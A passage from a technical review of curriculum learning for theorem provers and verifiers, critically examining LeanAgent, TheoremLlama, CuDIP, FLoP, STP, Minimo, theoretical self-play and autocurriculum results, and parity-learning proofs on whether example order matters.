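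Kumarappan and colleagues considered ordering theorems by dependency but rejected it because a theorem can depend on many results and still be easy, or on only a few and be very hard. They acknowledge that proof length may measure the work of checking a proof better than the work of finding it. For example, LeanAgent proved Wedderburn's little theorem, that every finite division ring is a field, in a single step using a library fact, so its own score would rank this well-known theorem among the easiest.

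The curriculum orders whole repositories, starting with the one that has the most easy theorems. Using the number of easy theorems rather than their share favours large repositories. In the first curriculum of 14 repositories, the order is almost the same as sorting by total number of theorems, largest first, with only two of the 91 pairs of repositories reversed. So the experiment can't distinguish "easiest first" from "largest first".

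### Checking LeanAgent's totals

LeanAgent proved 155 theorems that had lacked formal proofs. Kumarappan and colleagues compare it with the original ReProver and with ReProver+, a version they updated on all 23 repositories at once. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Repository | Missing proofs | LeanAgent, during training | LeanAgent, including attempts after training | ReProver | ReProver+ |
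|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 406 | 99 | 99 | 85 | 85 |
| SciLean | 294 | 22 | 27 | 24 | 25 |
| Mathematics in Lean | 29 | 14 | 21 | 14 | 16 |
| Formal Book | 29 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Five others | 120 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 878 | 141 | 155 | 127 | 133 |

LeanAgent's total includes both the theorems it proved during training and those it proved in a second round of attempts afterwards. Kumarappan and colleagues report no second round for ReProver or ReProver+. A second round can only raise the total, and is more likely to do so when the retriever has changed in between, so the comparison favours LeanAgent.

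If we count only attempts during training, LeanAgent trails ReProver+ on four of the nine repositories, ties on three and leads on two. Excluding miniF2F, LeanAgent proved 42 theorems during training, the same number as the original ReProver, while ReProver+ proved 48.

Even with the later attempts, LeanAgent only ties with ReProver+ on five repositories. On a sixth, a project about the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, it leads by one theorem, which it proved in one line by expanding definitions.

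The result on miniF2F is more convincing. LeanAgent attempted those problems only during training, and it still proved 14 more than either baseline. In a separate run on the 244 test problems, it proved 93 and ReProver proved 83. But many of the new proofs use general-purpose tactics that need no retrieved facts, so it isn't clear that a better retriever explains the gain.

ReProver+ is also the wrong baseline for a claim about order. It was trained on all the data together, so the comparison shows the effect of training on one repository at a time, not whether one sequence of repositories is better than another.

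### Curriculum order against popularity order

To answer that question, Kumarappan and colleagues compared their curriculum with a *popularity order*, which sorts the same 14 repositories by GitHub stars. They made the comparison under four training methods. They trained either on one repository at a time or on a growing pool that contained the new repository and all the earlier ones, each with and without *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), a method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data.

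They measured forgetting by the retriever's recall, the share of the facts needed for a proof that appear among its top ten suggestions. The *forgetting measure* is the average gap between the retriever's best past recall on each old repository and its recall now. *Backward transfer* is the average change in recall on old repositories after training on new ones, so a positive number means later training helped with earlier material. Both can be positive at once, since the retriever may improve on an old repository and then lose part of the gain.

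The table gives the curriculum's result first and the popularity order's second. The proof counts are totals across three repositories that together have 360 missing proofs.

| Training method | Theorems proved | Forgetting (lower is better) | Backward transfer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repository at a time | 49 v 41 | 0.85 v 6.53 | 1.21 v 0.51 |
| One at a time, with EWC | 36 v 34 | 2.11 v 4.04 | 0.76 v 1.04 |
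| Growing pool | 39 v 41 | 4.06 v 10.50 | 0.73 v −0.20 |
| Growing pool, with EWC | 37 v 43 | 3.80 v 11.44 | −0.39 v −1.34 |

The curriculum reduced forgetting under all four methods and improved backward transfer under three. The difference was even bigger in the largest drop in average recall within any window of five evaluations. For LeanAgent's own method (the first row), this drop was 0.18 with the curriculum and 7.60 with the popularity order.

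The results for proofs are much less consistent. With the curriculum, the system proved more theorems when it trained on one repository at a time, but fewer when it trained on a growing pool. This was despite the retriever forgetting less than half as much with the curriculum in the growing pool. Kumarappan and colleagues argue that lower forgetting explains LeanAgent's success at proving theorems, but these two comparisons are evidence against that. They do caution that the forgetting measures mean something different when old data stays in the training set.

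Even the reduction in forgetting might come from the small size of the later stages rather than from putting easy material first. The curriculum runs roughly from the largest repository to the smallest, so its last stages contain little data and involve few weight updates, which alone could leave earlier learning more intact. Testing a random order, a reversed curriculum and a plain sort by size would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiments that compared proofs took between four and nine days each, which may be why Kumarappan and colleagues tried only one alternative order.

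### Sorting individual examples by proof length

Other researchers have sorted individual training examples. *TheoremLlama* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3, an open language model with eight billion parameters, to write Lean proofs from proofs in ordinary English. It sorted 106,852 theorems from Mathlib by the number of steps in their proofs, shortest first.

The model proved 76 of the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F with sorting and 63 without it. On the other half, it proved 85 with sorting and 72 without. Because the gain was 13 problems on both halves, an unusual set of test problems is less likely to explain it. But Wang and colleagues report only one result for each version, so the difference could still reflect chance variation between training runs.

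Sorting also changed which examples the model saw alongside each theorem. Wang and colleagues used block training, which fills the space before each training example with the examples that precede it in the dataset. In a sorted dataset, these have proofs about as long as the one the model is learning to write, whereas in an unsorted dataset they could be any length. The model may have done better because it saw easy theorems first, or because it saw better-matched examples alongside each theorem.

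Removing block training lowered the result on the test half to 57. Wang and colleagues did not test a version without either method, so their results can't show what sorting does on its own.

*CuDIP* (Shi, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) ranks individual proof steps by difficulty, defined as the number of tactics still needed to finish the proof. A ten-step proof therefore supplies steps at every difficulty from 10 down to 1, and the last step in proving a very hard theorem counts as easy.

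Shi and colleagues first trained their model on the whole dataset by supervised fine-tuning. They then put it through four rounds of *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Here the answers were possible next tactics. To score a tactic, they applied it, tried ten times to finish the proof from there, and took the share of attempts that succeeded. They scored a sample of the positions this way and trained another language model to estimate the scores of the rest. The first round used positions one step from the end of the proof, the second used positions two steps away, and so on.

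After four rounds, the prover solved 38.5% of each half of miniF2F. When Shi and colleagues combined the same four sets of positions into one round, it solved 35.6% of one half (seven fewer problems) and 36.4% of the other (five fewer). On ProofNet, a set of 360 undergraduate-level theorems, the difference was about two theorems.

These small gains may come from updated training data rather than from going from easy to hard. In the four-round version, the prover generated new candidate tactics at the start of each round, so later rounds trained it on choices it was currently likely to make. The single round lacked these updates. Shi and colleagues could have tested the order directly by running four rounds and mixing positions of different difficulty in each.

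### A curriculum that favoured shortcuts

Ranking positions by their distance from the end of a proof is an older idea. *Towards Finding Longer Proofs* (Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2019) applies it in FLoP, a prover that learns arithmetic by reinforcement learning. When FLoP has a proof of a training problem, it replays the proof until one step remains and lets the network finish. Once the network succeeds often enough, FLoP leaves two steps, then three, and so on. If FLoP has no proof yet, the network explores from the beginning. When it proves a problem for the first time, the number of steps left to the network goes back to one.

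Zombori and colleagues tested this at three levels, without giving the prover any proofs to start from. At the first level, which covered single sums and products, the prover solved everything with or without the curriculum. At the second level, which had longer calculations such as ((3 + 4) · 2) + 6 = 20, it solved 75% of the test problems with the curriculum and 46% without it.

The third level put calculations on both sides of the equation, and the result reversed. With the curriculum, the prover solved 3% of the test problems, compared with 47% without it.

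The failure came from the kind of proof that the curriculum encouraged. There are two ways to prove

$$(1+1)+(2\cdot 2)=(0+2)+4.$$

One proof calculates both sides and checks that they match. The other matches the parts, since 1 + 1 = 0 + 2 and 2 · 2 = 4. Matching the parts gives a shorter proof, but it works only when the corresponding parts happen to be equal. Zombori and colleagues inspected the proofs and concluded that the curriculum made the prover better at finding short proofs of the training problems, and that it then overfitted to them.

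An easy-to-hard order can therefore help on one set of problems and do serious harm on another, even with the same method. Here the only harm was missed proofs, but a verifier that learned a similar shortcut from short, simple examples might accept wrong answers to longer problems. This is only an inference from provers, since Zombori and colleagues did not train a verifier.

They also point out that ranking whole theorems by difficulty requires guessing how hard a theorem is before knowing its proof. Dependency orders have the same limitation. LeanAgent gives unproved theorems infinite difficulty, and Peano's order covers only problems that the first agent had solved.

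### Filling gaps in difficulty

Reordering can't help if the training set has nothing between the theorems a prover can already prove and those far beyond it. Aygün, Orseau and colleagues (2021), in *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay*, studied provers that start with no proofs and learn from their own attempts. Their system tries every problem repeatedly, with time limits from 3 to 3,072 seconds. It tends to prove easy theorems first and learns from them, so a rough curriculum emerges without anyone ranking the problems. But a prover that learns only from successes gets stuck when the next theorem is much harder than the last one it proved.

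Their remedy was *hindsight experience replay*, a technique from reinforcement learning that turns failed attempts into training data. Suppose a prover knows that Alice is Bob's parent and Bob is Charlie's, and tries to prove that Alice has a great-grandchild. It fails, but it does derive that Alice is Charlie's grandparent. Training then treats that statement as if it had been the goal. The steps that led to it become examples of useful steps, and other statements from the same search become examples of unhelpful ones.

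One failed search can generate thousands of statements that can each serve as a goal, so the system keeps only a sample. It favours short statements because a complete proof in this system ends in a contradiction, which is the shortest statement.

Aygün and colleagues tested the method on 1,116 problems from 20 areas and trained a separate set of networks for each area. Without learning, the basic prover solved 490. Learning from successful proofs raised this to 753, and hindsight replay raised it to 949. The prover E, which relies on many hand-designed rules, solved 972 given up to seven days per problem.

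The gain from hindsight replay was largest where the basic prover had the fewest successes to learn from. In two related areas with 278 problems, the basic prover solved 15. Learning from successes alone raised the total to 20, and adding hindsight replay raised it to 152. These two areas account for about two thirds of the overall gain. In a geometry area where the basic prover already solved 86 of 164 problems, the system learned to solve all 164 with or without replay.

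These results fit Aygün and colleagues' explanation for stalled learning. In a later version of the work, they write that large gaps in difficulty can make training "harder or even impossible". The results suggest that a curriculum may fail because it lacks intermediate problems, even when its order is sensible. They don't show that one order of the same examples beats another, because hindsight replay adds new examples.

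The new goals are limited to statements the prover happens to reach while trying to prove something else. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a system that also uses these goals to train a *conjecturer*, a model that proposes new statements for the prover to attempt.

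## Provers that set their own next problems

A prover that trains on its own successes shapes its own curriculum, because the problems it currently solves provide the training data for its next version. Some systems also write new problems.

### Expert iteration

In *expert iteration*, a prover attempts every problem in a set, a proof checker picks out the correct proofs, and the prover trains on them and then attempts the set again. The method comes from 2017 research on programs that play board games. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) applied it to a language model that writes Lean proofs and showed that the prover can work through a set of problems from easy to hard without anyone ranking them.

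Suppose a set has three problems, and the prover initially solves the first in one of 2 attempts, the second in one of 1,000 and the third in one of a billion. With a few attempts at each, it will probably solve only the first. If training on that proof raises its chance on the second problem to one in five, it will probably solve that one in the next round, and it may later solve the third. The order depends on what the prover can do at each point, so a different starting prover might solve the same problems in a different order.

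Polu and colleagues restarted training from the same base model in every round, using human proofs and all the distinct proof steps found so far. The order in which the prover solved problems therefore affected what was in the training set, but the prover did not train on its solutions in that order.

To test whether the loop progresses from easy problems to hard ones, they generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones at depths from 0 to 6. They supplied proofs for 100 other, easy inequalities but none for the 5,600. The loop eventually proved six of the 800 inequalities at depth 6. A second loop, which kept sampling from the initial model without retraining it, proved none of them. The number is small, but retraining led to proofs that repeated sampling alone did not find. The experiment did not compare different orderings of the problems.

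The loop produced smaller gains when Polu and colleagues added problems that people had chosen. They wrote 327 competition-style exercises in Lean, and the loop proved 100 of them. With 64 attempts per problem, the final model solved 36.6% of the test half of miniF2F, compared with 33.6% for the starting model and 35.2% for a model trained in the loop without the exercises or the inequalities.

Other systems use variations of the same loop. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), Goedel-Prover trains a series of provers, each of which learns from the proofs earlier ones found and then attempts new problems.

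All such loops need problems that the current prover can sometimes solve. These ran low at one point during training in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), when 79,000 statements remained unproved and only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at them succeeded, about one in 19,000. Further training on those few proofs had almost no effect.

### Minimo's search for harder conjectures

One remedy is to write new problems at the right level. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* describes Minimo, in which one language model both proposes conjectures and helps prove them. The model starts with random weights and has only the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic. The system restricts the model's choices as it writes, so that even before training its conjectures are well formed, though many are false or trivial.

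Minimo is designed to generate conjectures that are hard but provable. When it finds a proof, it measures the conjecture's difficulty by the probability the current model assigns to that proof. Conjectures count as hard if the model was unlikely to find their proofs. The model is trained to associate statements with their difficulty, and the system then prompts it for hard ones. As the prover improves, old conjectures become easier to prove, so the conjecturer has to produce different ones to satisfy the same prompt.

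Minimo also uses hindsight replay to get extra examples of conjectures with known proofs. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* reports that both the conjectures and the prover improved over training, but that the conjecturer reverted to easy statements without these extra examples.

The conjectures also grew longer, and lengthening a statement is an easy way to make its proof harder to find. A conjecturer could, for example, turn *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* into (*a* + 0) + (*b* + 0) = (*b* + 0) + (*a* + 0). The new statement takes more steps to prove, but the prover learns almost nothing from them. Rewarding difficulty alone does not distinguish such statements from ones that need a new idea.

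### The Self-play Theorem Prover

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) uses the same two roles in Lean and Isabelle. It starts from a language model that already knows some mathematics, and it runs for about 50 rounds, compared with Minimo's five. Each round works as follows:

1. The conjecturer receives a theorem with its proof and one lemma from that proof. It writes a related conjecture.
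2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture, and 32 at each statement in a human dataset that it has not yet proved.
3. The proof checker picks out the correct proofs, which become training data for the prover.
4. The system selects the conjectures that were barely provable, and trains the conjecturer to write more like them.

"Barely provable" means that at least one attempt succeeded but no more than a quarter did, or one to eight out of 32. The proof must also use the lemma supplied in step 1, which keeps the conjecture related to its source. A filter then removes statements that look needlessly complicated, and the system reweights the rest so that the conjecturer doesn't end up producing statements on only a few topics.

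Whether a conjecture meets the lower limit depends on luck. If the prover has a 1% chance of proving a conjecture on each independent attempt, all 32 attempts will fail about 72% of the time. The system then treats a true and suitably hard conjecture like a false one.

In the Lean experiment, the system generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a large set of statements translated from ordinary language. The previous best was 13.2%, by a different model. STP also proved more than expert iteration did when Dong and Ma ran it from the same starting model with the same number of attempts per round. Many of the remaining statements cannot be proved. Dong and Ma checked a random 20 of them by hand and judged that 16 were accurate translations but 13 were unprovable, for example because the original problem left out an assumption. From this sample,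 they estimate that a perfect prover could prove between 38.7% and 68.5% of the dataset, so STP had proved between 42% and 74% of the provable statements.

The table shows results on two other benchmarks, with 3,200 attempts per problem.

| Model | miniF2F, test half | ProofNet, test part |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.3% | 21.0% |
| Starting model after ordinary reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 22.0% |
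| STP, using only LeanWorkbook as its human dataset | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| STP, also using the other parts of miniF2F and ProofNet | 65.0% | 23.9% |

The gains are large on miniF2F's competition problems and small on ProofNet's undergraduate mathematics. Like miniF2F, LeanWorkbook consists largely of competition-style problems, so most of the conjecturer's source material was in the area where the prover improved most.

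STP's training carries weights from round to round, and Dong and Ma found that the model could forget earlier skills. They therefore periodically retrained the base model on all the correct proofs found so far, and produced the final model in a similar way. As in Polu and colleagues' loop, most of the curriculum's benefit thus seems to come from the proofs it helped to find, not from updating the weights in a particular order. Including proofs of conjectures in the final training raised benchmark scores by two to three percentage points, compared with using only proofs from LeanWorkbook.

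### Filtering out artificial statements

Even with its filter, STP produces some odd conjectures. For example, given the theorem that *n* − 1 divides *n*^*k* − 1, the conjecturer generated the statement that dividing *x*^*n* − 1 by *x* − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is a weaker version of the source theorem. Dong and Ma suggest that it may still help the model connect algebra with number theory.

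In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a language model's conjectures are redundant. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 40 files from Mathlib and asked for as many similar theorems as possible, in up to 15 rounds per file. Of 12,289 conjectures, 10,950 were valid Lean, but only 4,130 of those were new, meaning Lean could not prove them directly from an existing theorem or an earlier conjecture. A standard automatic tactic failed to prove 3,776 of the new ones.

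These filters cannot determine whether a conjecture is true, and a false conjecture passes the last two easily because it cannot be proved. LeanConjecturer also does not adjust difficulty to the prover while generating conjectures. Onda and colleagues used a separate prover to look for proofs, and found that training it on conjectures about one area of topology improved its results in that area.

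Newer systems try to avoid generating artificial statements in the first place. *ANCORA* (2026) generates tasks for Verus, a tool for checking proofs about computer programs. It instructs a model to make an existing problem slightly harder or easier, depending on what the system needs next. The instructions forbid changes that only rename things or that add properties already implied by the original problem. Any change in difficulty must involve a proof skill that is useful elsewhere.

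*Propose, Solve, Verify* also generates programming problems whose solutions a formal checker can verify, and reports that its solver's first-attempt success rate rose by up to 9.6 times. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes a system that starts from axioms alone and, unlike Minimo, stores useful theorems as lemmas for later searches. It reports that the system discovered tens of thousands of theorems and solved some problems written by people.

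### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that under certain conditions a prover and conjecturer will keep expanding what the prover knows. Here, a prover *knows* a theorem if its attempts succeed at a rate of at least *p*, a fixed number such as one half. The argument goes as follows:

1. Treat every theorem as a node in a graph.
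2. Draw an edge between two theorems only if their success rates differ by at most *p*/2 for every prover of the kind under study.
3. Start with some theorems whose proofs are available. Assume that training on them produces a prover that knows all but a small fraction ε of them.
4. Have the conjecturer move from these theorems to neighbouring ones. If the prover succeeds at rate *p* on a theorem, it succeeds at rate *p*/2 or better on each neighbour. With *p* = 1/2, it needs at most four attempts on average to prove a neighbour.
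5. Check the new proofs, train on them, and repeat.

Two theorems can be neighbours if they are about equally hard for every prover, even when neither helps to prove the other, so the edges do not represent logical dependencies.

To guarantee fast growth, the graph must also be well connected. For any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share, 1/κ, of the edge ends attached to them must belong to edges that lead out of the set. If every theorem has four neighbours and the graph has no cycles, more than half of the edge ends lead out, so κ = 2 works. If the theorems form an endless line, a run of 1,000 theorems has 2,000 edge ends, but only two lead out. This share shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so no fixed κ works.

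Under these conditions, Chen and Li prove that the number of known theorems grows exponentially. In each round, their lower bound on that number is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-1/(2\kappa^2)}\right)^2.$$

With κ = 2 and ε = 5%, the bound grows by about 18% per round. If ε reaches 12.5%, the bound stops growing. On the endless line, a prover can add at most two theorems per round, one at each end of its set of known theorems.

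Chen and Li assume that the graph is well connected but do not measure this in real mathematics. Their one example of how to draw edges uses discrete logarithm problems, which ask for the power that produces a given number. These problems form a ring, which does not meet the connectivity condition. The rule for edges is also strict, because it must hold for every prover. Zombori and colleagues' arithmetic prover learned shortcuts that worked on its training problems but failed on most test problems of the same kind, so problems that look alike may not be neighbours in the graph.

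The theorem also allows for forgetting. It guarantees that later provers know more theorems, but not that they still know the earlier ones.

### Two clusters and a bridge

A larger set of known theorems does not necessarily let a prover reach more new ones. Chen and Li show this by counting the theorems within one step of the known set, including the known theorems themselves.

As an example, 20 theorems could form two clusters, A1 to A10, perhaps about inequalities, and B1 to B10, perhaps about divisibility. Each theorem is a neighbour of every other theorem in its cluster. A single edge, the bridge, joins A10 to B10.

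One prover knows theorems A1 to A6, and another knows A1 to A3 and B1 to B3. Both know six theorems, but the first is within one step of only the ten theorems in cluster A, while the second is within one step of all 20. A benchmark that tested only the theorems they know would give them the same score.

The starting point also affects when a prover reaches each theorem. Suppose the conjecturer proposes every neighbour of every known theorem in each round, and the prover keeps everything it learns.

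| Starting theorems | Known after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| A10 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| A1 and B1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A prover that starts from A1 and trains for two rounds learns only one theorem from cluster B. If it starts from A10 instead, or if one example from B is added, it learns the whole cluster in two rounds.

The difference is larger if the conjecturer makes a single chain of proposals, moving to a random neighbour each time. From A1, the chain takes nine steps on average to reach A10, because each theorem has nine neighbours. At A10 it has a one in ten chance of crossing the bridge, and otherwise it goes back into the cluster. Reaching cluster B therefore takes 100 steps on average, or 10,000 if each cluster has 100 theorems. Running many chains at once would shorten the wait, but most proposals would still concern the cluster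 where training began.

Chen and Li propose a *diversity measure* for a set of training theorems. It starts from a random training theorem, takes a fixed number of random steps, and measures how evenly the possible end points cover the graph. If μ(*x*) is the probability of ending at theorem *x*, and π(*x*) is the share of time that an endless random walk would spend there, the diversity is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_x \mu(x)^2/\pi(x)}.$$

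The maximum score is 1. With one random step, the first prover's six theorems score about 0.50 and the second's about 0.97. Chen and Li also prove that a high score guarantees a large number of theorems within reach. In this example, their formula gives a minimum of 10 theorems for the first prover and 18 for the second, and the true numbers are 10 and 20.

They then design a conjecturer that favours neighbours with high diversity, which makes it more likely to leave a cluster. They analyse it on graphs where every theorem has a link to each of several other clusters. With 100 theorems per cluster and links to four other clusters, a random proposal leaves the cluster about 4% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the new conjecturer. Chen and Li do not prove a similar speed-up for other clustered graphs, such as one with a single bridge.

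### What a learner can save by choosing its own problems

Chen and Li's theorem is about how much a prover can learn. In separate theoretical work, researchers study how much training a learner can avoid by choosing its own problems, an approach they call an *autocurriculum*.

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, study a learner with a large pool of problems and an *outcome verifier* that can tell whether a final answer is correct. In the first setting, the learner can also ask a teacher for complete worked solutions, which are resource-intensive. Their algorithm uses the outcome verifier to find problems that the current model gets wrong, and requests solutions only for those. It trains a new model on these solutions, combines that model's answers with those of the earlier models, and repeats.

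The second setting has no teacher. The learner starts with a model that sometimes produces correct reasoning, and generates many attempts to find examples to learn from. The table gives the approximate requirements, leaving out constants and smaller factors. Π is the set of candidate models, ε is the target error rate, and *C* measures roughly how many attempts the starting model needs to produce correct reasoning.

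| What the learner pays for | Without a curriculum | With an autocurriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions from the teacher | log\|Π\| / ε | log\|Π\| · log(1/ε) |
| Attempts generated by models | *C* · log\|Π\| / ε | *C* · log\|Π\| · log(1/ε) + log\|Π\| / ε |

With a target error rate of 1%, the number that multiplies log|Π| falls from 100 to about 4.6 in the first row. In the second row, it falls from 100,000 to about 4,700 if *C* is 1,000. The constants could be large, so these numbers show how the requirements scale, not how much a developer would save. The learner still needs about as many problems as before, but most of them don't need worked solutions.

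This curriculum concentrates on the learner's current failures rather than running from easy problems to hard ones, whereas expert iteration learns only from successes. Learning from failures is possible in the first setting because a teacher can supply the solution to a problem that the learner would never solve alone.

The results assume that the outcome verifier is always right and that some model in Π answers every problem correctly, but they assume nothing about how hard the problems are. The result about worked solutions in the table also assumes that the models are deterministic and that each problem has one correct answer.

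In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues let the learner create shorter problems from longer ones. The task is to predict the final state of a process that applies the same unknown rule *T* times, such as keeping a running total on a clock face. Any stretch of the process is itself a shorter problem, so the learner can learn short stretches first and then join them.

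If the learner can request any intermediate state, labelling every step takes at least *T* labels. The curriculum needs about 2^(*c*√log *T*) labels for some constant *c*, which eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of *T*. At realistic lengths, the value of *c* matters a lot. For *T* = 65,536, the square root of log₂ *T* is 4, so ignoring smaller factors, the curriculum would need 16 labels if *c* were 1, but 65,536 if *c* were 4, which is no saving.

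The curriculum also makes a weaker starting model good enough for reinforcement learning, because the model has to succeed only on short stretches at first. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. The curriculum requires an accurate outcome verifier and a deterministic process in which the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Ordinary arguments can rarely be split this way, because a late step may depend on an assumption made at the beginning.

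### Generating training cases for a verifier

A developer could train a verifier in a similar way, with one model writing correct and faulty solutions and the verifier practising on the ones it finds hard. The results above are not direct evidence that this would work, because they concern provers or learners that have an exact check.

The idea of "barely provable" does not transfer directly to training verifiers. One successful proof in 32 attempts shows that a theorem is true, because the proof checker has accepted it. A verifier that answers only yes or no would be right about half the time by guessing, so one correct verdict in 32 shows nothing, and the correct verdict has to come from a source other than the verifier.

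A proof checker can often supply the correct verdict for programs and formal proofs. For ordinary prose, a developer might insert a known fault into a sound argument, but the verifier would then practise only on the kinds of fault that someone thought to insert. Missing checks are common enough that *Test-Time Scaling with Weak Verifiers via Self-Play* proposes a method for solving problems without a strong verifier, though the method applies when a model is in use, not when a verifier is being trained.

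Training mainly on cases the verifier gets wrong also raises the share of examples with wrong labels. Suppose that 2% of the generated cases have the wrong label, and that the verifier judges 95% of cases correctly whether or not the label is right. It will disagree with the label on 4.9% of cases because of its own mistakes, and on another 1.9% because the label is wrong. If training uses only these disagreements, 28% of its examples will have wrong labels. If the verifier improves to 99% accuracy, that share rises to 67%. A curriculum that worked well early in training could therefore start to teach the verifier mistakes later.

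In the two-cluster example, suppose cluster A contains arithmetic slips and cluster B contains missing assumptions. If training starts with arithmetic slips and each new case is a small variation on an old one, the verifier may become very good at catching slips but hardly ever see a missing assumption. Its accuracy on the generated cases would keep rising, and the gap would show up only on cases from outside the curriculum. Training the generator and the verifier together would supply new errors, but they might all come from the same cluster.

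## Whether the order of examples changes what a language model learns

A language model trained on a fixed set of examples stores what it learns in its weights, so the order of the examples can matter only by changing those weights. Mathematicians have proved that this effect can be large for one artificial task, but in experiments with language models it is often too small to distinguish from chance.

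### A task where order provably matters

A *parity function* takes a string of bits, but its label depends only on a hidden subset of them. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the bits in that subset. For example, if there are four bits and the hidden subset is the first and third, the label is the first bit times the third.

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| −1, +1, +1, +1 | −1 |
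| +1, −1, +1, +1 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1, +1 | −1 |
| +1, +1, +1, −1 | +1 |

These four inputs are *sparse*, meaning that few of their bits are −1, and they reveal the answer at once because changing the first or third bit changes the label, while changing the others does not. *Dense* inputs, in which about half the bits are −1, reveal much less. A program that kept a list of all possible subsets could still use them, because each dense input rules out about half the list. But a neural network learns by gradually improving a guess, and *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) explains why that fails on dense inputs. Across all 16 inputs, every wrong guess matches the label exactly half the time, even if it includes one of the two hidden bits, so the network can't tell when it is getting closer. With 100 bits, five of them hidden, there are about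 75 million possible subsets.

Training only on sparse inputs is not enough either, because the network identifies the hidden bits but still makes errors on dense inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel prove that training on sparse inputs first and dense ones second solves the problem efficiently. But their curriculum includes inputs that a network trained without it never receives, so the gain could come from the extra data rather than the order.

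Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, removed this difference by giving both networks the same pool of data, in which a small share ρ of the inputs are sparse. One network trains on the sparse inputs first and then on the whole pool. The other draws random batches from the whole pool throughout. When the target is the parity of *k* hidden bits among *d*, the first network learns it in about *d* steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the second needs at least about *d*².

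The lower bound comes from a formula for the accuracy of the second network. After *T* steps, it is at most

$$\frac12+\frac{TPA}{\tau}\sqrt{\binom{d}{k}^{-1}+C_k\,\rho^2\mu^{4k}+\frac1B}.$$

Here *P* is the size of the network, *A* is a cap on the gradients, τ is the amount of noise in each update, and *B* is the number of inputs per batch. μ measures how sparse the sparse inputs are, and *C*ₖ depends only on *k*. The three terms under the root reflect the chance of guessing the right subset, how much the sparse inputs help, and random variation between batches. When all three are very small, the network needs many steps to do better than random guessing.

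The *d*² bound requires ρ to be below about *d*⁻⁴, a network of size about *d*, noise of at least about 1/*d*, and batches of at least 1/ρ² inputs. With 100 bits, at most about one input in a hundred million can be sparse, and each batch needs at least 10¹⁶ inputs. Abbe and colleagues state the result for *k* of at least 6, but putting these sizes into the formula gives the full *d*² only when *k* is at least 8. The bound doesn't cover training without added noise, for which no proof technique exists. The curriculum result assumes a two-layer network trained one layer at a time with a special loss function.

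Strictly, the theorem compares two ways of sampling examples from a pool, not two orders of the same examples. In the same number of steps, the network trained with the curriculum gets many more sparse inputs.

Abbe and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with four hidden layers, using batches of 64 and 100 bits, five of them hidden. As sparse inputs became rarer, the number of steps the network needed rose without the curriculum but stayed constant with it. When half the inputs were sparse, the curriculum slowed learning.

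Easy examples can also mislead a learner if the hard ones follow a different rule. Cornacchia and Mossel define a function that depends on one hidden subset of its input bits when few of the bits are +1, and on another subset when many are. Training on inputs of the first kind teaches the network nothing about the second subset. They prove that for every curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a function like this that a network cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps.

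### No measurable effect on deductive reasoning

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, looked for an effect of order in language models, using three kinds of artificial problem whose difficulty they could set exactly:

- Chains of arithmetic, in which each step uses the result of the one before. The models trained on problems with 1 to 5 steps and took tests with 6 to 18.
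- Sums of quantities listed in a story. Training used 2 to 10 quantities, and the tests used 11 to 19.
- Knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Training used 3 to 6 characters, and the tests used 7 to 10.

One study compared five schedules for ordering training examples by difficulty. One drew examples at random from every level. Two trained on a single level at a time, in order of either increasing or decreasing difficulty. The last two started with the easiest or the hardest level and gradually added the others. The researchers trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, both by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Every schedule had the same number of weight updates.

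No schedule was consistently better than random sampling. The table shows the share of the longest arithmetic chains (11 to 18 steps) that four of the models solved after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

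Training made a large difference to some models, but the order of examples made almost none. On the longest sums, random order led slightly, by 0.53 to 0.52 for Llama 1B, 0.87 to 0.85 for Llama 3B and 0.59 to 0.58 for Qwen 0.6B.

Each number in the table is based on about 1,000 test problems, so two equally good models could differ by up to four percentage points by chance. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect but not a small one. Mordig and colleagues calculated their error bars by resampling the test results, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

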